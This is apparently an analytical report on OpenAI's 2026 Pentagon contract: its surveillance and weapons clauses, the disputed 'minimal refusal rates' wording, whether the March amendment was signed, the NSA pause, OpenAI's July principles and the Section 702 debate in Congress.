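The published text does not settle whether Altman is right. OpenAI could rely on the phrase "safety and oversight protocols", but the same sentence includes "operational requirements", which the Pentagon could cite in response. Tillipman wrote that the outcome depends on unpublished language about how the permission relates to OpenAI's control of the stack. She also found it ironic that the Pentagon had objected to a private company constraining its use of AI, then apparently accepted a system that the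 company can change on its own. However, Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman suggested much the opposite, that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did".

A model's refusal can interfere with an operation more than a contract ban. thezvi argues that in an emergency Claude would have done the work and the lawyers would have argued about it later, whereas ChatGPT might refuse while lives were at stake.

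The Pentagon seems unlikely to tolerate many refusals. In a memo of 9 January, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms, and a disputed contract document published by The Intercept, which seeks "minimal refusal rates", supports that reading. She also reports that the agency that buys for civilian departments had proposed a clause forbidding AI systems to refuse work because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Altman told employees in early March that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

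The amendment does strengthen OpenAI's position on tracking Americans through purchased data. Before March, a classifier that blocked such tracking would have blocked something arguably lawful and arguably allowed by the contract. Now OpenAI can say that the classifier enforces a term the Pentagon signed. thezvi makes this point, and it may be the amendment's most useful practical effect, because OpenAI can build a safeguard around its own reading of the clause without waiting for a court to confirm it. The amendment doesn't similarly support a classifier that blocks mass surveillance of foreigners or a weapons use that Pentagon policy permits.

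### Could OpenAI walk away?

OpenAI says of a possible government breach, "As with any contract, we could terminate it". This is misleading about government contracts. Tillipman explains that under the ordinary federal rules, a contractor that disagrees with the government typically has to keep working and seek relief afterwards, usually money, through the Contract Disputes Act. The government can end a contract whenever it finds this convenient.

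OpenAI's agreement probably follows different rules because it updates the June 2025 award, which was an other transaction agreement. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to such agreements, so the parties have whatever rights they negotiated. OpenAI may have negotiated the right to suspend service as soon as it finds a violation, or it may have accepted a long dispute process much like the ordinary one. The published clauses do not mention termination, notice periods or how much time the government would get to correct a breach.

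Writing existing law into a contract benefits OpenAI even if it adds no new prohibition. A company generally cannot sue because the government violated someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, and that person may never learn of the violation. If the contract requires compliance with the Fourth Amendment, OpenAI can treat a violation as a breach of its own agreement, Tillipman notes in Washington Technology.

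Using that right would be risky. Many of the disputed cases depend on the meaning of words such as "intentionally", and if OpenAI withdrew its models and a court later found no violation, OpenAI would itself have broken the contract. The government could also retaliate. When roon asked Altman whether a dispute over legality might end with OpenAI being declared a supply-chain risk, as Anthropic had been, Altman said he was worried about it. He wrote that OpenAI would fight if it had to, but that the possibility "clearly exposes us to some risk".

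Asked whether OpenAI would turn off the tool if the government broke the rules, Altman said yes, though he thought this very unlikely. He said OpenAI would refuse an order it was confident was unconstitutional, but would not withdraw the system over a lawful military decision it disliked. His promise is clearest for flagrant abuse and much less clear for bulk analysis of purchased data, which the March clause restricts but which no court has clearly held to be unconstitutional.

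OpenAI has to discover the surveillance before it can end the contract over it, so termination would come after the harm. OpenAI might also be unable to leave cleanly. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The same could happen to OpenAI once its models are part of daily operations. Updating a classifier to block only the offending use would be quicker and less drastic, so the unpublished terms on the safety stack matter more than the right to terminate.

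### Does the contract lock in the law of February 2026?

OpenAI says the contract locks in surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today." This claim matters most for Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's directives, which can change without a vote in Congress.

The published wording offers only limited support for the claim. It gives a date for just one authority, Directive 3000.09, cited as "dtd 25 January 2023". Tillipman thinks the date suggests a fixed version but does not prove it. She would want wording such as "as in effect on" a particular date to be sure. None of the published references to surveillance law includes such wording.

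OpenAI's staff defended the claim in different ways. According to *All Lawful Use*, Katrina Mulligan said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. *All Lawful Use* also warned that the Pentagon could change many of the relevant rules at any time. An unstated intention offers little protection if the Pentagon did not share it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that citing a law by date in a contract preserves the law's current wording, and said that "any of the chatbots" would give a similar answer. thezvi asked ChatGPT, which disagreed about everything except possibly the directive. Relying on 150 years of Supreme Court decisions and a leading treatise on American contract law, Howard and Versweyveld also concluded that OpenAI's claim about autonomous weapons appears to be wrong.

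A change in Pentagon policy could weaken the weapons paragraph where the contract doesn't tie a limit to a dated version of that policy. Suppose Hegseth replaced Directive 3000.09 with a policy that required neither human control nor rigorous testing. The testing requirement might survive, because the contract spells it out and ties it to the 2023 version. The limit on independently directing weapons probably would not, because it applies where "Department policy requires human control", without specifying a date, and the new policy wouldn't require it. Even the 2023 version leaves the Pentagon much of the decision about when a weapon is ready.

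The limits on surveillance of Americans now depend partly on how the March ban is read. If the ban forbids surveillance in its own right, a later change in the law should not weaken it. If it covers only what the law already forbids, Congress or the president could loosen it without OpenAI's agreement, unless OpenAI can show that both sides meant the law as it stood in February 2026.

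## Has anyone outside seen the signed amendment?

Nobody outside OpenAI and the government has publicly reported seeing a signed copy of the March amendment. Axios saw the wording before the two sides had signed it, and OpenAI published the same wording on its website. A lawsuit has since led the Pentagon to release hundreds of pages of its contracts with AI companies, but the latest OpenAI document that reporters have described from that release is dated 27 February, three days before the amendment.

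### Evidence of a signature

On the evening of 2 March, accounts differed on whether the amendment was finished. Axios' sources said that nobody had formally signed the new language. OpenAI wrote that it and the Pentagon had "worked together to add additional language to our agreement", which sounds complete, but it gave no signing date or signatory. Sam Altman was vaguer, writing that the company had "been working with the DoW to make some additions". Some coverage soon omitted Axios' caveat that the language was unsigned. A legal news digest, GigaLaw's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Agreement to Prohibit Domestic Surveillance*, reported OpenAI as saying that the deal "had been amended".

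These accounts are compatible if the negotiators had agreed on the wording and left the paperwork for later. But Emil Michael's agreement to the wording may not have bound the Pentagon until a contracting official signed the amendment.

The closest thing to a later confirmation came in September 2026, when OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company's restrictions "are also reflected in our signed agreement". But he listed only the three red lines from February, beginning with "mass domestic surveillance", and did not mention purchased data or the March ban on surveillance that falls short of "mass". On OpenAI's reading of the February text, his statement would be true even if the Pentagon had signed only that text.

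The Pentagon's 1 May announcement doesn't settle the question either. It named OpenAI among eight companies that had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the eight were already on contract and others were still finalising details. OpenAI was presumably already on contract, since it had signed in February, but that doesn't mean the contract included the amendment.

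OpenAI and the Pentagon probably signed the amendment. OpenAI has presented the clauses as part of its agreement since March, and a Pentagon official defended the "added language" to Axios on the day of the announcement. The Pentagon also had little to gain by backing out of wording it had just accepted in public. But this is an inference from their behavior, and neither side has given a signing date.

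### Requests for the text

OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the signed amendment. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan at first promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the relevant terms, according to The Intercept. No such explanation had been published by Tuesday 3 March, when she told a user on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." When The Intercept asked for specific wording, another spokesperson replied with links to Altman's earlier posts.

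Alan Rozenshtein, the former Justice Department lawyer, called it "bizarre" to promote a contract to the public without letting people read it. He saw two unpleasant possibilities. OpenAI might know that its red lines have no force and have written the contract for publicity, or it might sincerely understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. Publishing the contract would help more in the second case, because outside lawyers could point out where the two interpretations differ.

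Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, has also asked about the contract, in a March letter to Altman that her office announced on the 23rd (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). She had apparently learned little by 6 July, when she complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth that the Pentagon had given no details of the breadth or substance of its classified AI contracts, except that they allowed "lawful operational use" (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full terms agreed with all eight companies by 20 July, including changes that either side had proposed during negotiations.

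One of her questions was whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as those of 28 February, which comes close to asking whether the amendment exists. A plain "yes" would have been ambiguous without the contract text. Her footnote cites an OpenAI web page that is dated 28 February but also contains the 2 March update, so the Pentagon could have meant the terms with or without the new clauses.

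Warren also urged companies to publish their contracts. Her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026) lists seven recipients. OpenAI, the only one of the eight companies not listed, had received its own letter in March.

### The lawsuit and the released papers

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency fails to produce them. It applies to the Pentagon but not to private companies such as OpenAI. The Intercept sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and by September it had obtained more than 400 pages. They cover the Pentagon's 2025 prototype contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and later amendments.

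The Intercept found in the papers that all four companies had agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models and to run simulated crises with its staff. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. The four contracts also share a passage about refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". OpenAI was therefore working under a contract that named intelligence analysis as a purpose well before it announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services. The contract and the announcement are compatible, since military commands also analyse intelligence.

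Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in war, said the papers cast "some doubt on the supposed contractual limits" on military use. The papers show a closer partnership than the companies had advertised. But a description of joint work is weak evidence about the limits on it, particularly when the government has blacked out so much. It withheld descriptions of the new products and services the Pentagon was buying, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

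The release is also incomplete. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the contracts that put the other companies' models on classified networks. Google's and xAI's may contain a section on "System Oversight", like the redacted one in OpenAI's February paperwork. Nothing released about either company has such a section, but without those contracts it is hard to tell whether this counts in OpenAI's favour.

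### The two February modifications

Two of the released OpenAI documents matter most here. Both are modifications, the formal documents by which the parties change an existing contract.

The earlier modification, P00003, expands the June 2025 prototype deal. The Intercept received a text of the modification and a separate document that OpenAI and the government had both signed on 6 February. The signed document indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of P00003. It is now disputed whether the released text is the one they signed.

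The later modification, dated 27 February, extends OpenAI's services to the Pentagon's classified networks. It is the legal form of the February agreement. The Intercept doesn't give the modification's number, but it is probably P00004, because contracting offices normally number modifications in order.

Neither document could contain the March clauses, because OpenAI and the Pentagon worked them out after both documents existed, in response to criticism of the contract text that OpenAI published on 28 February. A signed March amendment would have a later date and, under the usual numbering, would be P00005 or higher. The Intercept mentions no such document, and in September it still described the 27 February version as the "latest iteration" of the agreement.

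The Pentagon's files may still contain a later modification. The government may not have finished releasing OpenAI's papers, or it may have withheld that document in full. The parties might also have recorded the clauses in a letter or another document that the search missed. But the same gap would exist if nobody had signed an amendment, so the released papers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Nobody has reported finding any trace in them of a clause keeping the intelligence agencies out, either.

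### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The released text of P00003 caused a separate argument over its list of deliverables, which included the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The text defined these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request.

A military customer has reason to want this. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a targeting officer would find that useless. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". That may overstate it, because a model could accept lawful targeting work and still refuse to track a senator. But the quoted definition doesn't require any minimum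 safeguards, and OpenAI had publicly promised not to supply models with their "guardrails off".

OpenAI denied agreeing to the clause. Evans told The Intercept that the document looked like an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the Pentagon had removed it before signing. The Intercept had reason to doubt this, because it had requested only final, executed documents and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts.

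A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the government would send the correct one, though there was no definite timeline.

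In between, Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in Michael's office, told The Intercept that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised to fully explain how the wrong document had got through the Pentagon's checks, but then stopped answering. As of its September report, The Intercept had received neither the explanation nor the correct version.

The mix-up is plausible. Because the signatures were on a separate document, an official could have paired them with the wrong draft, and a lawyer relying on the Pentagon's file could have repeated the mistake. Evans's denial was also unusually flat for a company spokesperson, and the correct P00003 would disprove it if it were false. The lawyer's retreat is weaker evidence, because it came only after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and because the government produced no replacement document to support it.

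The Pentagon's own denial was narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if the parties had signed the clause on 6 February and dropped it three weeks later. The 27 February version has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything beneath it, so outsiders cannot check the newer text either. (The Intercept has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. That is worth knowing, although the documents came from the Pentagon.)

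P00003 came weeks before the March clauses, and the disputed clause dealt with refusals, not surveillance, so the episode is not evidence that the March clauses are missing or that OpenAI misquoted them. A contract could still ban spying on Americans even if the model seldom refuses requests, though the ban would then depend more on OpenAI's monitoring and the Pentagon's good faith.

OpenAI says the Pentagon's draft of P00003 changed before it was signed, which is a reason to give unsigned text less weight. The language that Axios saw on 2 March was also unsigned, so it could have changed too, although OpenAI's publication of the same words makes this unlikely. The government also had trouble identifying which version of its own contract was final. If a March modification emerges from the lawsuit, readers will want to see the signatures and the clauses in the same document.

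Evans's denial also suggests that OpenAI can discuss its signed terms. He told a reporter that a particular phrase was not in the "executed contract". OpenAI could also state that the two March clauses are in it and give the date the Pentagon signed them.

### Why public databases don't help

USASpending.gov leaves out other transaction agreements such as OpenAI's, so the main public source for them was another government website, the Federal Procurement Data System. According to Poulson, in late February 2026, just as OpenAI was closing its deal, the government began redirecting that site to SAM.gov, where users need an account to see the same records. When he wrote in March, software could still fetch the data through an older channel, but the new system sharply limited how much a user could download with software.

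The databases also contain false entries. Poulson reports that a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, had inserted two invented $1 awards to OpenAI to demonstrate a weakness in the system. Lovelace said he had reported the problem to the responsible inspector general in mid-2025, but the entries were still there. OpenAI's real contract with Cyber Command attracted almost no notice until Poulson wrote about it.

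Better access would be of limited help, because these databases track money and dates and do not normally include a contract's wording. The entry for OpenAI's prototype agreement, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, shows its last change on 31 March 2026, four weeks after the amendment. The only changes it lists since the original award are the one-year extension and a one-dollar increase in the potential value. The entry gives no reason for the latest edit, which could equally reflect the March amendment or a clerk catching up on the February paperwork.

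## Have the ban and the pause held since March?

As far as outsiders can tell, both the ban and the pause have held. No agreement that lets the NSA use OpenAI's models had become public by 6 December 2026. There is less evidence about the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the Pentagon's two satellite agencies, because press coverage has focused on the NSA. The Intercept reported no breach of the surveillance ban in its September article on the released contract papers, but a breach would be unlikely to appear in such papers.

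The lack of news is only moderate evidence that the ban and the pause have held, because a breach on a classified network would be classified. It is slightly stronger evidence for the pause, since OpenAI's leaders had promised, according to Boaz Barak, to announce any change publicly. But OpenAI and the NSA have since kept other important dealings private for months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that several AI companies, including OpenAI, had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. These conversations between the companies and the Trump administration began in the summer but became public only in December.

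That account is consistent with the pause because OpenAI was warning the NSA, not selling it a service. But it shows that the two were in closer contact than the March announcement might suggest. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. That gives the NSA a strong reason to want the models, because breaking foreign codes is a large part of its job. The administration asked the companies to pause the encryption work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

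### What the NSA wants

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, was following White House policy when he said in August that the agency wanted "all the models". A national security directive issued in June told defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay, Defense One reported. It also encouraged the government to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one.

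The NSA was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, but parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. A second supplier would make such an interruption less disruptive, and OpenAI is an obvious candidate. Defense One (2026) later described AI as becoming part of everyday work in spy offices, so the NSA's demand is unlikely to fade.

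Kosiba didn't say which models the NSA was using, and "access" could mean several things, as Defense One pointed out. The NSA might use a model on the company's servers, run a version inside a government system, or get access only for security tests. His remark shows that the NSA wants more models, but not that it has asked OpenAI to end the pause.

Kosiba also promised that humans would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Those checks would not be enough to satisfy the March ban if the NSA ever became a customer under the same terms. An analyst could confirm that the agency had lawfully bought an American's location records and still break the ban by using an OpenAI model to track that person.

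### Testing a model and using it for intelligence

An executive order in June gave the NSA a central role in testing AI models for dangerous hacking abilities. The agency develops a classified test, and its director consults other offices before deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order forbids compulsory licensing.

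Only the last step is voluntary. Breaking Defense reported that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not hear about it. It quoted Christopher Koopman, the head of a think tank, who complained that companies cannot see or contest the classified test. The government's influence may go further in practice. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

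OpenAI takes part in government testing. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists it among the companies in the White House's voluntary review process, whose rules the government has not published. OpenAI has also had a testing agreement with CAISI since 2024. A spokesperson confirmed in May that the agreement was continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

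The government was able to influence the release of GPT-5.6. The White House had already previewed the model's abilities when the administration asked OpenAI in June to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman told employees that this was not the arrangement the company preferred for the long term. The administration had cleared a broad launch by 7 July, Axios reported.

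None of these accounts shows that the NSA itself has tested an OpenAI model. It seems likely, though, because the agency has a role under the June order and VandeHei believes no other federal agency has the staff and skill to probe the best models for weaknesses.

Such a test would be compatible with the purpose of the pause as long as the NSA was learning about the model rather than about people or foreign governments. For example, the NSA could build a dummy network and ask a model to break in. Asking the same model to list the contacts of a phone in Karachi would be intelligence work, and the results may include Americans.

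The difference is harder to see when the NSA tests a model on real targets. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Such an evaluation could find a real flaw in an Iranian network, which the NSA could then use to break in. If the agency did this with an OpenAI model, it could call the work a test, while OpenAI could call it the use that the Pentagon had said would not happen. The published affirmation has no definition of "used" that would settle the argument.

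### Cyber tools and other ways to get access

OpenAI has also been offering its models to government cyber defenders. On 21 April, seven weeks after it announced the pause, it demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal staff, some from national security agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Officials who wanted access had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers. The article doesn't list the NSA among the guests, but the agency's network defenders are natural customers for such a tool. If one of them signed up, that would break the promise as worded, even with no surveillance involved.

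In September OpenAI gave federal agencies another way to buy its services, through the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the civilian government. Eligible federal bodies pay no licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and half price for usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. It is unclear whether an NSA office would be eligible, or whether the pause covers purchases made outside the Pentagon contract.

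The pause doesn't apply to foreign governments. In April OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that they could apply for the cyber model. By July it had cyber partnerships with eight countries, including Australia, Canada and France. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in November the company gave NATO that access and helped the alliance's staff build AI agents in an exercise.

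These are defensive projects, and there is no sign that an ally has used them to spy for the NSA. But Five Eyes members routinely exchange intelligence. If a British agency analysed intercepted messages with an OpenAI model and sent its findings to the NSA, the NSA would benefit without having used OpenAI's services.

### The July principles

On 8 July OpenAI published five pages of principles for its work in national security and law enforcement, which it applied to its existing Pentagon work as well as to future deals. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), David Kris, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division under President Obama, helped guide the drafting and gave his independent judgement. The company also held listening sessions for employees. The announcement leaves out what Kris advised, so readers can't tell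 whether OpenAI followed his advice on surveillance.

The principles overlap with the March ban, but neither is simply stricter than the other.

| | March ban | July principles |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Any domestic surveillance | "Mass domestic surveillance" |
| Conduct | Deliberate "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" | "Unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", and certain abuses such as retaliation |
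| Purchased data | Expressly included | Not mentioned |
| People protected | U.S. persons and nationals | A government's own population and anyone else within its jurisdiction |
| Who accepted it | OpenAI and, by its account, the Pentagon | OpenAI |

The biggest weakness is the return of the word "unconstrained". Critics had attacked it in the February contract, and the March ban left it out. Surveillance that an agency has authorised and placed under some constraint could pass this part of the test. The DIA's purchases of phone location data would have a fair chance of passing, as they might have had under the February wording.

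The principles are stronger in other ways. They cover "analysis", while the March clauses did not rule out Brad Carson's argument that searching stored data is not surveillance. They also extend to undocumented immigrants and foreign students, whom the March ban omits. OpenAI rejects using AI to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them. That rule would probably cover a system that guessed immigrants' religion from purchased phone records and used the result to choose whom to investigate.

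The definition of *mass* is unclear, however. OpenAI defines domestic mass surveillance as "mass surveillance (as defined above)" directed at people inside the country, but that earlier definition lists abuses without specifying how many people must be affected. The list includes retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights, but it is unclear whether retaliation against a single journalist would count.

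For now, the Pentagon has to follow the March ban, and OpenAI is supposed to refuse anything its July principles rule out. The difference between the ban and the principles would matter more if OpenAI negotiated a separate contract with the NSA, because nothing it has published requires it to repeat the March clauses there. A contract that followed only the July principles could let analysts search purchased data about Americans, as long as the NSA had authorised the searches and set some limits on them.

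OpenAI's principles "do not categorically exclude" using its technology for intelligence operations. That is compatible with the pause, which only postponed the NSA's use of the technology, but OpenAI would not have to change its principles to allow that use.

Another passage in the principles seems to apply to agencies like the NSA. OpenAI says that where oversight rules are underdeveloped, they may sometimes need to change before it deploys a model. In other cases, it thinks carefully structured work with an agency can help improve the rules, even in settings "where our visibility may appropriately be limited". Changing the rules first resembles Noam Brown's wish to let democratic institutions act before the intelligence agencies got access. Working with an agency to improve them would let OpenAI start sooner, and the principles leave OpenAI to choose between the two approaches.

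By accepting limited visibility, OpenAI has also retreated from its February promise that its system would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. The July approach relies more on government overseers with the right authority and access, supported by audit logs or misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them. This may be more realistic, because an inspector general can demand to know where a file of phone records came from and an OpenAI engineer probably can't. But it means the public has to trust the government's internal checks, which failed to prevent the programmes that Edward Snowden exposed.

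OpenAI described its February restrictions as "consistent with" the principles. That description is reasonable for mass surveillance but less so for weapons. In February OpenAI ruled out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but in July it objected only to systems that operate without appropriate human authorisation and limits.

Neither the principles nor the announcement mentions the pause or the NSA, and the announcement lists the three February restrictions without the March ban. These omissions are not evidence that the ban or the pause has ended, since a statement of general policy doesn't have to repeat every term of one contract. But OpenAI could easily have confirmed both when it told the public what its Pentagon agreement forbids.

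OpenAI expects to develop the principles case by case, as judges develop common law. It plans to share these precedents within the company, subject to secrecy rules, and to communicate any resulting changes "directly", but it doesn't say to whom. Unless OpenAI's leaders keep the promise Barak reported, a decision to serve the NSA could set a precedent that no one outside the company ever reads.

### Money for oversight, and the promised working group

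OpenAI's principles depend on government overseers, and in August the company promised democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). Over the following year, it plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the records behind a decision made with AI, including what the user asked, how the model answered and which other software the model used.

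Such records could help with disputed cases like the query about a mosque in Tulsa. An inspector general with the full record and the power to question the analyst could find out who supplied the data and whether the analyst meant to monitor Americans.

But the offer depends on records that the Pentagon controls. OpenAI did not announce that the Pentagon had agreed to keep them or to open them to reviewers, and it named no oversight body that had accepted its help. The findings would also stay with authorised officials, which is hard to avoid with classified work, so the public might never learn of a breach that the tools uncovered. It is also somewhat awkward that part of the help OpenAI is offering overseers is credits for the product whose use they are supposed to examine. OpenAI tries to limit this problem by promising that the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible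 and that the institutions will control the evidence.

In its March update, OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon planned to set up a working group of leaders from AI companies, cloud providers and the department's policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to be an important forum for discussing privacy and new AI capabilities.

It is unclear whether the group ever met. OpenAI does not mention it in the July announcement and principles or in the August plan, although all of them deal with the subjects it was meant to discuss. The Pentagon may never have convened it, or it may have met privately. The planned membership included the Pentagon and its suppliers but nobody from Congress, the courts or civil-liberties groups. The group could have helped OpenAI and the Pentagon agree on what "tracking" means, but it would have been a poor substitute for the democratic process that Brown had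 in mind.

### Congress, Section 702 and purchased data

In its July announcement, OpenAI took up part of Brown's argument. The company wrote that many of the most consequential questions about AI in national security should be answered through the democratic process. It also supported legislation on the riskiest military uses, including domestic surveillance, but did not name a bill.

The main surveillance fight in Congress this year has been over Section 702, the part of FISA that lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages. Congress passed a short extension in April. The House then voted 235–191 to renew the law for three years, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). The bill did not require agencies such as the FBI and NSA to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for information about Americans.

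That bill did not become law, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Collection continued under year-long orders that the secret FISA court had last issued in March. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that the government may keep using those orders until they expire. If Congress has still not acted when that happens in March 2027, FISA's older rules will govern that surveillance. The government would then generally need a separate court order to get the Karachi engineer's messages from an American company.

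Senior officials don't want to wait for that, and in November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters hoped to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has to pass every year. As of 18 November, lawmakers had not decided whether to do so.

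Whether the programme is reformed could depend on when Congress renews it. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) noted that Democrats won a majority in the midterm elections and would probably reform the programme in the new Congress. Yet Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, two leading Democrats on intelligence, were pushing to renew it before that Congress takes office. Privacy advocates accused them of defying the voters, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

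While the pause lasts, the NSA is not supposed to use OpenAI's models on Section 702 messages, whatever Congress decides. A warrant rule would matter most to OpenAI after the pause ended. Analysts would then need a judge's permission to look up the cousin in Detroit, whatever search tool they used. If Congress renewed the law without such a rule, OpenAI's contract might be the main thing stopping the NSA from using the company's models for these searches, and lawyers already disagree about whether the March ban covers such searches.

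Purchased data is a separate problem, because neither the lapse of Section 702 nor a simple renewal would stop the purchases. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, the privacy group EPIC called on Congress to address Section 702 and data purchases together by requiring court orders for searches about Americans and closing the "data broker loophole". The renewal effort failed in June without achieving either change.

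The defence bill gives reformers another chance to change the law. The March ban restricts what the Pentagon may do with purchased data only when it uses OpenAI's models. Unless the law changes, the DIA could still buy a year of Americans' phone locations and analyse them with a model from a company that had not asked for such a ban.
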